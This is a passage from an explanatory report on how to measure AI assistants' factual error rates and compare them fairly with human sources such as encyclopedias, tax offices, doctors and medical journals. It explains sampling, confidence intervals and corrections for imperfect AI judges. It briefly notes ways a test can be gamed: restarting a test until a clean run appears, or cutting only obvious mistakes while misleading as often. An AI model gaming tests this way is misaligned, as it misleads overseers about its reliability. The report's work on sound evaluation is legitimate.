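Full Fact repeats its questions daily, which shows how stable the answers are, but its 22 questions, like the GAO's six about Medicare, can't represent everything people ask. Wei and colleagues asked models the same questions 100 times and found that the answers a model gave more consistently were more often right.

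### Two tests of voting information

Questions about how to vote suit an audit well. Officials publish the right answers, and a mistake can cost someone their vote.

De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six chatbots for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation. They wrote 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten US states and compiled a full answer to each from official sources. An AI model checked the 900 English replies for possible faults, and seven analysts then graded them.

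The analysts judged 6% of the 900 replies inaccurate, 6% outdated and 16% incomplete or unclear. The error rate is 6% if only inaccurate replies count as errors, 12% if outdated replies also count, and 29% if incomplete or unclear replies count too (the researchers' total, which differs from the sum of the categories because of rounding).

The researchers put the share of replies that could seriously mislead a voter at 12%, but their own grading rules suggest a higher figure. They call a reply incomplete if its main point is right but it leaves out a required step, which could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. A voter could therefore lose their vote because of a reply that contains no false statement.

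The researchers picked states where election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, so the rates are probably worse than the national average. They also asked each question only once. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete replies fell from 71% to 55%.

A larger study followed in the autumn. Gardner (2026) announced the results for Innovating for the Public Good, the nonprofit she founded, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, a good source of questions that people really ask. They collected 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races and voting rules.

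In a sample from October, 5.1% of the answers across all subjects had a clear factual error. Of the answers about voting logistics, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were inaccurate or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

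Anthropic told NPR, for *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had obtained comparable results on the web. Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, since De la Fuente and colleagues, who also used developer interfaces for five of their six chatbots, warn that these may lack the instructions and election safeguards that companies add to their consumer products. But if the web version did about as badly, inactive safeguards don't explain Claude's score. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

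### Companies' tests on real conversations

Unlike these testers, the companies can see what people ask assistants in private, so their figures are the most likely to reflect ordinary use.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.2 on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations and used a judge model with web access to check the answers for errors. By this measure, GPT-5.2 made at least one error in about 6% of its answers with web search and 12% without.

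The method tends to miss false claims that no web page discusses, because the judge searches for contradicting evidence and finds none. Outsiders don't have the conversations, so they can't repeat the test or check OpenAI's claim that the prompts are typical.

The flagged conversations that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra raise the error rate and limit which errors the test can find. Users can flag only the mistakes they notice, so the set misses plausible falsehoods that they believe. A model could therefore improve on flagged conversations by making fewer obvious mistakes while misleading people just as often.

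Google told the *Times* that AI Overviews are more accurate than Gemini 3 alone, which gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's own test. The comparison is probably right, but it doesn't show how often AI Overviews are wrong. If SimpleQA doesn't reflect what people search for, Google could run the same audit on a random sample of real searches and publish the result.

### Why the figures run from 5% to 90%

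The study in which assistants failed financial questions 57% of the time used a very strict definition of failure. Saturn, a British company that sells AI tools to financial advisers, put 121 questions to 18 models, five times each. Randall reported that an answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline.

Incomplete answers made up 55.5% of the failures, or about 32% of all answers. Invented rules accounted for 6.1% of the failures and outdated guidance for 2.3%, together about 5% of all answers. The remaining failures, about 21% of all answers, may or may not have been false statements. So between 5% and 25% of answers gave the user false or outdated information. That is still bad for financial advice, but it does not mean the answers were wrong most of the time.

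Most of the other studies also support both a narrow count and a broad one:

| Study | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|
| Oumi, AI Overviews | 9%: wrong answer to the question | 61%: wrong, or not fully supported by sources |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, voting | 6%: inaccurate | 29%: inaccurate, outdated or incomplete |
| Gardner, voting | 5.9%: could mislead a voter | 13.9%: outdated or inaccurate |
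| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, news | 20%: major accuracy problem | 45%: any significant problem |
| Forum AI, elections | 36%: factual error | 90%: failure on accuracy, bias or sources |
| Saturn, finance | 5% to 25%: false or outdated content | 57%: anything required missing or wrong |

The narrow counts still range from about 5% to 36%, and much of that variation comes from differences in the questions. In Saturn's study, the models failed on 46% of the easiest questions and 88% of the hardest, under the same rules. Cheng and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro four tests, and it scored 84% when it could search the web, 76% from memory, 69% when it had to stick to a supplied document, and 46% on images. An article could correctly report any one of these as the model's accuracy, but readers would get very different impressions depending on which score it used.

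Measured error rates also depend on the version of the assistant. Free models failed Saturn's test 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. A company that tests its best model with web search and a journalist who tests the free version both produce valid measurements, but for different users.

Studies that cover nearly the same subject and define errors in nearly the same way can produce similar figures. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 12% of the English answers to voters were inaccurate or outdated. Gardner's figure was 13.9%, although her researchers wrote different questions, covered different races and tested a different set of products four months later.

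## Making human and AI error rates comparable

Google's AI Overviews answered 91% of Oumi's questions correctly. IRS offices got 54% right in 2025, counting only the visits on which TIGTA's staff received full help. *Nature*'s experts found an average of 2.9 problems per Britannica entry. These figures are no basis for ranking the three sources. Oumi used thousands of short questions on many subjects, while TIGTA used three, all about tax. Britannica's figure is a count, not a percentage, and it includes omissions, which Oumi did not count.

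### What has to match

Suppose a telephone help line and an assistant receive the same 1,000 questions, and each leaves 250 of them unanswered. The help line gets 100 wrong and the assistant gets 80 wrong, so the assistant is the more reliable of the two. In each row below the first, the auditor treats one source differently, and the help line comes out ahead:

| What differs | Assistant's error rate | Help line's error rate |
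|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 ÷ 1,000 = 8% | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| Questions: the assistant gets only the 200 hardest, which account for 50 of its errors | 50 ÷ 200 = 25% | 10% |
| Unit: the auditor divides the help line's errors by claims, at two claims per answer | 8% | 100 ÷ 1,500 = 7% |
| Definition of error: 40 outdated answers count against the assistant, but the help line's don't count | 120 ÷ 1,000 = 12% | 10% |
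| Abstention: the auditor leaves out the questions that the assistant didn't answer | 80 ÷ 750 = 11% | 10% |
| Judge: the assistant's judge wrongly flags 5% of its 670 correct answers | 114 ÷ 1,000 = 11% | 10% |
| Blinding: judges who know which replies came from people excuse 30 errors | 8% | 70 ÷ 1,000 = 7% |
| Effort: the help line's auditor checks quickly and finds half of the errors | 8% | 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5% |
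| Tools and time: the assistant can't search the web and gets 150 wrong | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% | 10% |

The assistant actually does worse only in the last row. In the other rows its replies are the same, and the difference comes from the audit.

The time limit can change whether people or an AI model scores higher. *PaperBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can replicate machine learning research. Eight people who had or were studying for a PhD in the field did the same work as OpenAI's model o1, with similar instructions. The model was ahead in the early hours, but the people overtook it after 24 hours.

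If a mismatch puts the better-scoring source at a disadvantage, the ranking still holds, but the measured gap is unreliable. In NPR's comparison of chatbots with search engines, for example, the chatbots failed less often even though their test was harder.

### Britannica's errors per claim

OpenAI has published error rates by claim, so it would be useful to have one for Britannica too. The formula is simple:

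error rate by claim = false claims per article ÷ claims per article

Neither number on the right is known. The best starting point for estimating the number of claims is a word count by Wikipedia volunteers, who found an average of 541 words per article across Britannica's 42 articles, although the experts may have read shorter or longer texts.

The number of claims in a 541-word Britannica article depends on how finely an auditor splits the text. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) divided 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews into 24,060 statements, or about one for every 41 words. At that rate, the Britannica article would have 13 statements. But 41 words usually contain several claims, since a sentence like "The Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987" makes one in seven words. One claim for every 20 words gives 27 per article, and one for every 10 gives 54.

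The number of false claims is just as uncertain, because of Britannica's objections and the errors that the experts may have missed. The table shows the error rate by claim under each assumption:

| Problems counted in the 42 articles | 13 claims per article | 27 claims per article | 54 claims per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 246, if the experts found only half | 45% | 22% | 11% |
| 123, as reported | 23% | 11% | 5% |
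| 62, if Britannica's objections were all right | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| 4, the serious errors only | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Even without the serious errors, which are relevant to a different question, the audit of Britannica gives an error rate anywhere from 3% to 45%. OpenAI reported that 4.5% of the claims by GPT-5 with extended reasoning were wrong. The same audit could therefore make Britannica look somewhat better than that model or ten times worse.

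The columns with 27 and 54 claims are more plausible than the one with 13, because most sentences in an encyclopedia state more than one fact. The rates in those two columns still range from 3% to 22%. The top two rows also overstate the error rate per claim, because they include omissions, which are not claims. If half of the 123 problems were omissions, for example, the rates would be about the same as in the third row.

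Someone could still count the claims in the texts that *Nature* sent out, which would give the denominator of the error rate. But experts would have to check every claim again to establish the numerator, and it would be easier to audit today's Britannica and an assistant together.

### Gene articles by people and by AI

FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organization, ran such a joint audit on Wikipedia. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes WikiCrow, a system that searches scientific papers and writes encyclopedia articles about human genes. WikiCrow wrote articles on 240 genes that already had a Wikipedia article longer than a stub.

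The researchers then drew statements from both sets of articles. They removed the formatting, replaced every reference with a number in brackets, and shuffled the statements so that the graders couldn't easily tell which encyclopedia each came from. Four outside experts opened the cited sources and decided whether each statement was "correct as cited". They graded 375 statements, of which 340 were usable:

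| Verdict | WikiCrow (171 statements) | Wikipedia (169 statements) |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but not supported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

This design meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison. The topics, judges, instructions and definition of error were the same for both encyclopedias. The gap in unsupported statements is 11 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 20, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

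The statements compared may have differed in length, though. A "statement" could contain several sentences, and it failed if any of them failed. The researchers split WikiCrow's text at references and paragraph breaks to imitate Wikipedia's structure, but if Wikipedia's statements were longer on average, they had more chances to fail.

The audit also measured whether the cited sources supported each statement, not whether it was true. The experts had instructions to ignore whether a statement was correct according to other sources. They failed true, specific statements that the cited paper didn't contain and passed false ones that faithfully repeated a mistaken paper. They also failed links to a general database if the reader would have to search it and piece the answer together. Skarlinski and colleagues later classified the failures themselves and attributed 26 of Wikipedia's 42, compared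 with 12 of WikiCrow's 23, to faulty reasoning or claims without any support in the citations. The other failures mostly involved citations that were misplaced or too broad. WikiCrow still did better on the more serious kind, but even Wikipedia's 26 statements were not necessarily false.

The experts disagreed on 9 of the 40 statements that more than one of them graded. As in *Nature*'s blinded study, this disagreement matters more for the percentages than for the ranking. It would be wrong to quote 24.9% as Wikipedia's error rate, or even as its rate of bad citations outside gene articles.

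The same researchers also tested their system on 248 multiple-choice questions about recent biology papers, where the comparison with people depends on how abstentions are counted. Nine people with or studying for a PhD in biology or a related field answered 67.7% of their questions correctly, slightly more than the system's 66.0%. But the system declined to answer more often. When it did choose an answer, it was right 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the people. These figures imply that the system gave a wrong answer to about 12% of all the questions and the people to about 24%. The system was therefore the better choice for someone who wants to avoid false answers, though neither had a clear advantage for someone who wants as many right answers as possible.

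The system ran mainly on GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current assistants. The method is much less dated, and repeating it with a current model would have a modest cost. WikiCrow's articles cost an average of $4.48 each, and the graders received $10 to $20 per statement.

### Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In October 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose articles and citations come from its Grok models. Early versions included articles that Grok had copied or adapted from Wikipedia, according to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025). Readers can suggest corrections but can't edit the text. Grokipedia would be an obvious subject for an audit like FutureHouse's.

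Researchers comparing Grokipedia with Wikipedia have mostly measured things other than errors. Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, compared the text and structure of the two encyclopedias. Trinity College Dublin reported on a comparison of nearly 18,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages with their Grokipedia counterparts. Many pairs were very similar, but a substantial group differed in style, sources and political leaning. Dolan (2026), in *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources*, described similar differences from another study. These findings are useful, but none of them is an error rate, and an article with fewer sources may have more or fewer errors.

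The blog post *How Do Wikipedia And Grokipedia Compare?* did score accuracy. It rated both encyclopedias' articles on seven topics, including Bitcoin and SpaceX, from 1 to 5. Every article got a 5 for accuracy, and the post concluded that AI can match the quality of a volunteer-edited encyclopedia. But one person gave all the ratings, knew which site each article came from, and did not count claims. Bayer found errors in 28 of 31 featured Wikipedia articles, so it is much more likely that the scale was too coarse to register errors than that all fourteen articles were free of them.

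If a Grokipedia article shares 90% of its sentences with the Wikipedia article it was copied from, the two also share most of their errors, and an auditor who samples whole articles will find little difference between them. A better audit would sample the sentences that Grok changed or added. For example, PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist, copied from Wikipedia, had an added sentence saying that her father died in May 2021. It cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie rock songs, which can't support a claim about 2021, although the claim could still be true.

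### Doctors' answers and models' answers

Medicine has better comparisons, because researchers can ask doctors and models the same questions. OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 health conversations, each with a list of points that physicians wanted a reply to make or avoid. *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, a set of 525 tasks of the kind that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. At least three physicians worked on the scoring rules for each task. Other physicians, matched to the task by specialty, wrote replies with web access and as much time as they wanted.

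The physicians' replies scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in OpenAI's product for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the physicians at 43.8, and Grok 4.2 scored lower, at 36.1.

OpenAI built the test and sells the winning product, which is a good reason for caution, but its choice of questions probably worked against its own models. Hicks and colleagues included examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models at about 3.5 times their usual frequency, and about a third of the tasks came from physicians who were trying to make the models fail. Nobody selected questions because doctors found them hard. GPT-5.4's lead is therefore unlikely to come from an easy set of questions. It could still come from the scoring rules, if they reward long, thorough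 replies, which models are more likely to write than busy doctors are.

Points depend on completeness and other qualities as well as truth, so a score of 43.7 doesn't mean that doctors were wrong 56% of the time. Agnoli and colleagues graded AI Overviews with the original HealthBench rules and found that 89% of the lost accuracy points were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors. The Decoder reports that doctors who tried ChatGPT for Clinicians before its launch rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. Neither that figure nor the product's score of 59 out of 100 is the share of its claims that are false.

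Agnoli and colleagues also found that the measured error rate depends heavily on how the check is worded. On questions where the rules included a general requirement to contain no incorrect information, 93.4% of AI Overviews passed. On questions where physicians had named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% made such a claim. One example was advice to monitor blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. Some of this gap comes from differences between the two sets of questions, but 28% of the Overviews that had passed the general check also made a claim that physicians had warned against. The same judge, GPT-4.1, ran both checks and found more errors when it was given specific errors to look for. An auditor who gives the judge a list of likely errors for checking an assistant's answers therefore has to provide an equally good list for checking the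 doctors' answers.

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a more direct comparison. Physicians with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, wrote replies to typical health conversations. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 replies for accuracy, communication and completeness, and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant, the free model, above both the physicians' and the older models'. But OpenAI published no error rate for either the physicians or the models, and didn't say whether the panel knew who had written each reply.

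Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller, blinded British study, *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*. Six senior diabetes clinicians answered 144 questions about patients' glucose readings, and a system based on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions using a library of guidelines. Three clinicians rated each reply without knowing its source. The system averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the clinicians 3.58, with the largest gaps in empathy and in how easily a patient could act on the advice.

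The system scored clearly higher overall, but raters raised a major safety concern in 3 of 432 ratings (0.7%) for each side. There was no sign that the system was safer, and three cases are too few to show that the two were equally safe. This is a reason not to treat a higher quality rating as a lower error rate, even when the blinding is good.

### Misquoted sources in medical journals

Medical journals provide an older human baseline for source support than WikiCrow's. Since the 1980s, researchers have checked whether papers cited in these journals say what the citing authors claim. They call a mismatch a quotation error, even if the citing authors paraphrased the source. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 such studies covering 32,074 quotations and estimated that 16.9% were wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1%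 to 20.0%).

About half of the errors were major. One paper made a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that didn't mention the condition. A typical minor error was a reference to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate had not improved in about 40 years.

The denominator had a large effect here too. Ten years earlier, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) had estimated the error rate at 25.4% from 28 studies. Many of those studies reported the number of references checked but not the number of quotations, which is higher because authors often cite the same reference more than once. For the new review, the researchers estimated the missing numbers from other studies, in which authors cited each reference 1.56 times on average. With that correction, the same 28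 studies gave an error rate of 17.0%, about a third lower.

The rates for people and AI look like this:

| Text | Cited statements without support | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| WikiCrow gene articles | 14% | Blinded experts |
| Medical journals | 17% (8% major errors) | Researchers, usually two per quotation |
| Wikipedia gene articles | 29% | Blinded experts |
| AI Overviews, Oumi's questions | 33% | HallOumi++ |
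| AI Overviews, health questions | 43% (53% before correction) | HallOumi |

The automated judge's strictness explains part of why AI Overviews appear to misuse their sources two or three times as often as medical researchers do. When Agnoli and colleagues had people check 100 statements from the health Overviews, the people found 33% unsupported, while the judge, HallOumi, classified 46% of the same statements as unsupported. The corrected estimate of 43% allows for this strictness, but its confidence interval is wide, from 31% to 55%.

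The rules also differ in ways that favor the Overviews. Many of the journal studies counted it as an error if an author cited a review article instead of the original research. AI Overviews often cite health websites that summarize research, and HallOumi accepts these if they contain the claim. Neither rate counts missing citations, which the journal studies didn't measure. In the health Overviews, a further 21% of all statements were uncited factual claims.

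So the Overviews are probably worse than medical journals at supporting their claims, but the table doesn't show by how much, or which contains more false claims. Agnoli and colleagues found virtually no relationship between how well an Overview's sources supported it and how accurate it was by the physicians' rules. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as the rest. A company that improves source support therefore may not have reduced its error rate.

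### What a human baseline should report

Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, complained that the field had no agreed way to measure human performance. The more recent *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to report how many people took the test, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had, what resources they could use, and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Developers without human results should explain what they used as a reference point instead.

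Benchmark reports often lack details about how people were tested. *HumanVQA* covers 49 benchmark reports with a human baseline. Of these, 47 include a score, but only one includes the screen resolution, although every question was about an image. A person who misses a detail on a small screen may look less capable than a model that received the full image.

Such details matter even in a careful study like that of Skarlinski and colleagues. They gave people about a week per quiz of 20 to 40 questions, paid them more for correct answers and allowed any online tool except AI. In a third round, several people scored above 90% on questions that others had got right only 66% of the time. The researchers found that some of the questions were on GitHub and that a Google search now led straight to the answers. They excluded the affected results, which would have made the human baseline far too high.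 Leaked answers can therefore inflate human scores as well as those of AI models, whose testers routinely worry that the answers were in the training data.

The ban on AI was also impossible to enforce. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) warns that people had access to AI tools in one set of tests, which may have raised their scores. This problem will grow. The Decoder cites a 2026 survey in which 72% of US doctors said they used AI in clinical practice. A baseline for doctors without AI shows what the model adds to unaided human knowledge, while one for doctors as they now work shows what a patient would get from an appointment. A company could choose whichever is easier to beat, so it should say in advance which one it will use.

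To compare factual reliability, readers also need to know how many questions people left unanswered and whether the judges graded human and AI replies together without knowing which were which. Otherwise they can't tell whether a difference comes from the replies or the grading.

### Reading an article and questioning an assistant

People read an encyclopedia article but ask an assistant questions, so even a careful audit that checks every sentence of the article and of the assistant's replies is open to the objection that it doesn't compare the two in the same use.

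Auditors can avoid much of this problem by starting with questions that people really ask. They put the questions to the assistant and have people look up the same ones in the encyclopedia within a fixed time. For each question, they record whether the person ended up with a right answer, a wrong one or none. The assistant and the encyclopedia are then both scored per question, and a gap in the encyclopedia counts as an abstention.

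Clauson and colleagues did something similar on a small scale with their drug questions. Suppose an encyclopedia has answers to 400 of 1,000 questions, and 8 of them are wrong. An assistant answers 950, and 38 are wrong. The encyclopedia is the more reliable source when it gives an answer, with an error rate of 2% compared with 4%. Which source leaves people with fewer false beliefs depends on what they do when they get no answer:

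| What people do without an answer | Wrong answers, starting with the encyclopedia | Wrong answers, starting with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Stop looking | 8 | 38 |
| Ask a specialist who is wrong 3% of the time | 8 + 18 = 26 | 38 + 1.5 = about 40 |
| Guess, and are wrong half the time | 8 + 300 = 308 | 38 + 25 = 63 |

The encyclopedia is safer for people who can ask a good specialist or are content not to know, but much worse for people who will guess when they can't find an answer. Asking both sources the same questions won't show that one is better for everyone, but it gives each kind of user the numbers they need.

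The method counts readers' mistakes, such as opening the wrong article or misreading a date, along with the encyclopedia's errors. Even the annotator who checked SimpleQA's answers made such mistakes on 1.3% of the questions. These mistakes should count for someone choosing where to take a question, because they are part of using an encyclopedia, but not for an editor who wants to know how many sentences need correcting. Auditors can separate readers' mistakes from the encyclopedia's errors by checking the article whenever a reader gets a wrong answer.

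Follow-up questions are harder to make comparable. A parent who wants to claim a 19-year-old as a dependent may not know that the child's income matters. A good adviser asks about it, and an assistant can too, but an encyclopedia article can only list the conditions and leave the parent to apply them. To compare the three fairly, auditors could give each participant a full set of facts about a made-up family and a natural opening question. Participants would reveal a fact to an adviser or assistant only when asked, while those using the encyclopedia would have to work out which facts mattered. The auditors would then grade every participant's final conclusion, so a true reply that left the participant with the wrong idea would count as a failure.

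## Sample size, imperfect judges and rare serious errors

An assistant answers far more questions than anyone can check, so an auditor has to estimate its error rate from a sample. The estimate can be inaccurate because the sample is small or unrepresentative, or because the judge makes mistakes. Fairly simple formulas can measure or correct much of this inaccuracy.

### Choosing which answers to check

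The simplest sound method is to draw a random sample from all the answers users received, so each topic appears in proportion to its real use. This works badly for high-stakes topics, which are usually rare. Suppose 2% of questions are about medicine doses, and 8% of the answers to them are wrong. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 20 on doses, of which perhaps one or two would be wrong.

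The auditor can instead draw 500 dose answers and 500 others. Say 40 of the dose answers (8%) and 15 of the others (3%) are wrong. The raw total, 55 in 1,000, overstates the error rate because dose questions make up half of the sample. To correct for this, the auditor weights each rate by the topic's real share of questions:

error rate = (0.02 × 8%) + (0.98 × 3%) = 3.1%

However, these 1,000 answers estimate the total error rate only about as precisely as a little over 500 answers drawn at random would.

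Pinterest uses a more elaborate version every day to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, explain that an item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score from another model. An AI judge labels the selected items, and the risk score does not affect its verdict. The system then divides each item's weight by its chance of selection.

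Reweighting works only if every item had some chance of selection. Pinterest therefore assigns a typical risk score to new items that lack one. Reweighting can't correct OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra on user-flagged conversations, because unflagged conversations had no chance of being included.

### How wide the interval is

If a share *p* of *n* answers is wrong, one good 95% confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is

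(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

For the 28 wrong answers out of 61 at tax offices, this method gives a range of 34% to 58% for the error rate. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods in simulations and recommends this one for right-or-wrong scores on 15 to 100 items. He advises against the popular bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, because its intervals were nearly always too narrow for samples this small.

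Even the 34% to 58% interval is valid only for a random sample, and TIGTA's was not random. The interval covers chance variation but not any bias from the choice of offices or questions.

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many answers. An auditor needs roughly 1,500 answers to estimate an error rate of about 4% to within one percentage point, and about 5,900 to estimate it to within half a point.

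Comparisons are more demanding still. Take the earlier example of an assistant that gets 80 of 1,000 questions wrong and a telephone help line that gets 100 wrong. If they received different questions, the interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points, so the assistant might not be better at all. If they received the same questions, the auditor can set aside those that both got wrong and use

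difference ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

where *b* is the number that only the help line got wrong and *c* the number that only the assistant got wrong. With 50 and 30, the interval is 0.3 to 3.7 points, which favors the assistant. Asking both sources the same questions can therefore also save a lot of checking.

### When no serious error turns up

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (*BMJ*, 1995) that a series of operations without a complication doesn't mean the risk is zero. The same applies to an audit that finds no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is *r*, the chance that *n* answers contain none is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/n, so with 95% confidence the rate is below 3/n. Showing that fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers are seriously wrong therefore takes about 3,000 answers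 with no serious errors.

A system with a serious error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would still give 1,000 answers without a serious error 37% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers if the auditor finds no serious errors, about 4,700 with one, and about 6,300 with two.

The 95% confidence level is arbitrary. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead bases the amount of evidence required on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, the developer should release the system only when the odds that it is unsafe are below 1 to 100. Suppose the system is initially equally likely to make no serious errors or to make one in every 1,000 answers on average. The developer would then need about 4,600 test answers without a serious error before release.

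Oversampling matters here too. In the earlier example, 3,000 random answers would include about 60 on doses. Even if none of those 60 had a serious error, the rate of serious errors on doses could still be as high as 5%. An auditor who mostly fears wrong doses should use the 3,000 checks on dose questions.

Random sampling becomes impractical for much rarer failures. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about 10 million answers to estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate. They reduced the work by finding where failures cluster. In one arithmetic problem about juggling, 82% of a small OpenAI model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Their software learned which details caused failures, used those details more often and reweighted the results to compensate, which cut the number of answers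 needed by a factor of up to 156. It's unclear whether factual errors cluster this neatly, since the researchers used problems in which they could freely swap the names and numbers.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance. Suppose a company restarts its test after every serious error until it gets 3,000 clean answers in a row. If the true rate of serious errors is 1 in 1,000, each attempt has a 5% chance of success, so the company would probably succeed within 14 attempts.

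*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit on the chance that the next answer contains a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. A simple estimate of this chance, known as Good–Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of answers checked. If 1,000 answers reveal five kinds of serious error that each occurred once, the estimate is 0.5%. The paper's limit stays valid however often testers look at the results, and it lets a developer fix known problems, keep testing and stop when the remaining risk is low enough. Li and colleagues tried it on records of coding agents, not on factual answers.

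### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An AI judge can check thousands of answers, but it misses some errors and raises false alarms. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, which is its detection rate. Its specificity is the share of right answers that it correctly leaves alone. If people measure both by checking some answers by hand, the auditor can correct the result:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

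If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity flags 10% of answers as wrong, the estimated true error rate is (0.10 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.87, or 8.0%. At that rate, 80 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The judge flags 72 of them and about 28 of the 920 right answers, for a total of about 100.

Rogan and Gladen proposed the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. Their version estimates the share of correct answers rather than wrong ones, so sensitivity and specificity swap places.

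False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. A judge with 97% specificity would flag 3% of a perfect assistant's answers.

Showing that false alarms are rare takes many hand-checked cases. In Oumi's hand check of 25 accurate AI Overviews, the judge raised no false alarms. A judge with a false-alarm rate of 11% would still raise none in 25 cases about 5% of the time (0.89²⁵), so the result is compatible with a rate of up to about 11%. This calculation counts each Overview as one case because claims in the same Overview are not independent.

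That uncertainty has little effect on Oumi's main finding. If the judge's raw result was that 56% of correct Overviews lacked full source support, correcting for a false-alarm rate of 11% and a sensitivity of 97% would lower that figure only to about 52%. But if the judge had flagged 10% of the Overviews, all of those flags could have been false alarms.

The correction can badly distort a comparison of two sources. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had an AI judge grade two small models on biology questions. Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but the judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with one shared set of hand-checked answers widened that gap to 33 points. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and was considerably better with Qwen's. A judge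 may also be better at grading an assistant's prose than a tax official's, so an auditor who compares the two should measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each.

Arawjo's simulations show that a judge's raw verdicts aren't safe to use even when the judge agrees closely with people. Researchers often use them after reporting such agreement. For ratings on a scale, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was around 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call "almost perfect". For right-or-wrong verdicts, better agreement reduced the risk but did not remove it.

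### A few human judgements and many AI ones

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human verdicts and uses the AI judge to adjust them:

true rate = human rate in the small sample + λ × (AI rate in the large sample − AI rate in the small sample)

Suppose an AI judge flags 10% of 100,000 answers as wrong. People check a random 1,000 of the 100,000 and find 7.5% wrong, while the judge flags 9.3% of the same 1,000. The sample seems to contain slightly fewer errors than the whole set, so the estimate should be higher than 7.5%. The increase is the gap between the judge's two rates, 0.7 percentage points, multiplied by a weight, λ, that depends on how well the judge's verdicts match the human ones. If λ is 0.7, the estimate is 7.5% + 0.7 × 0.7 percentage points, or about 8.0%. If the judge were useless, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rest almost entirely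 on the human verdicts.

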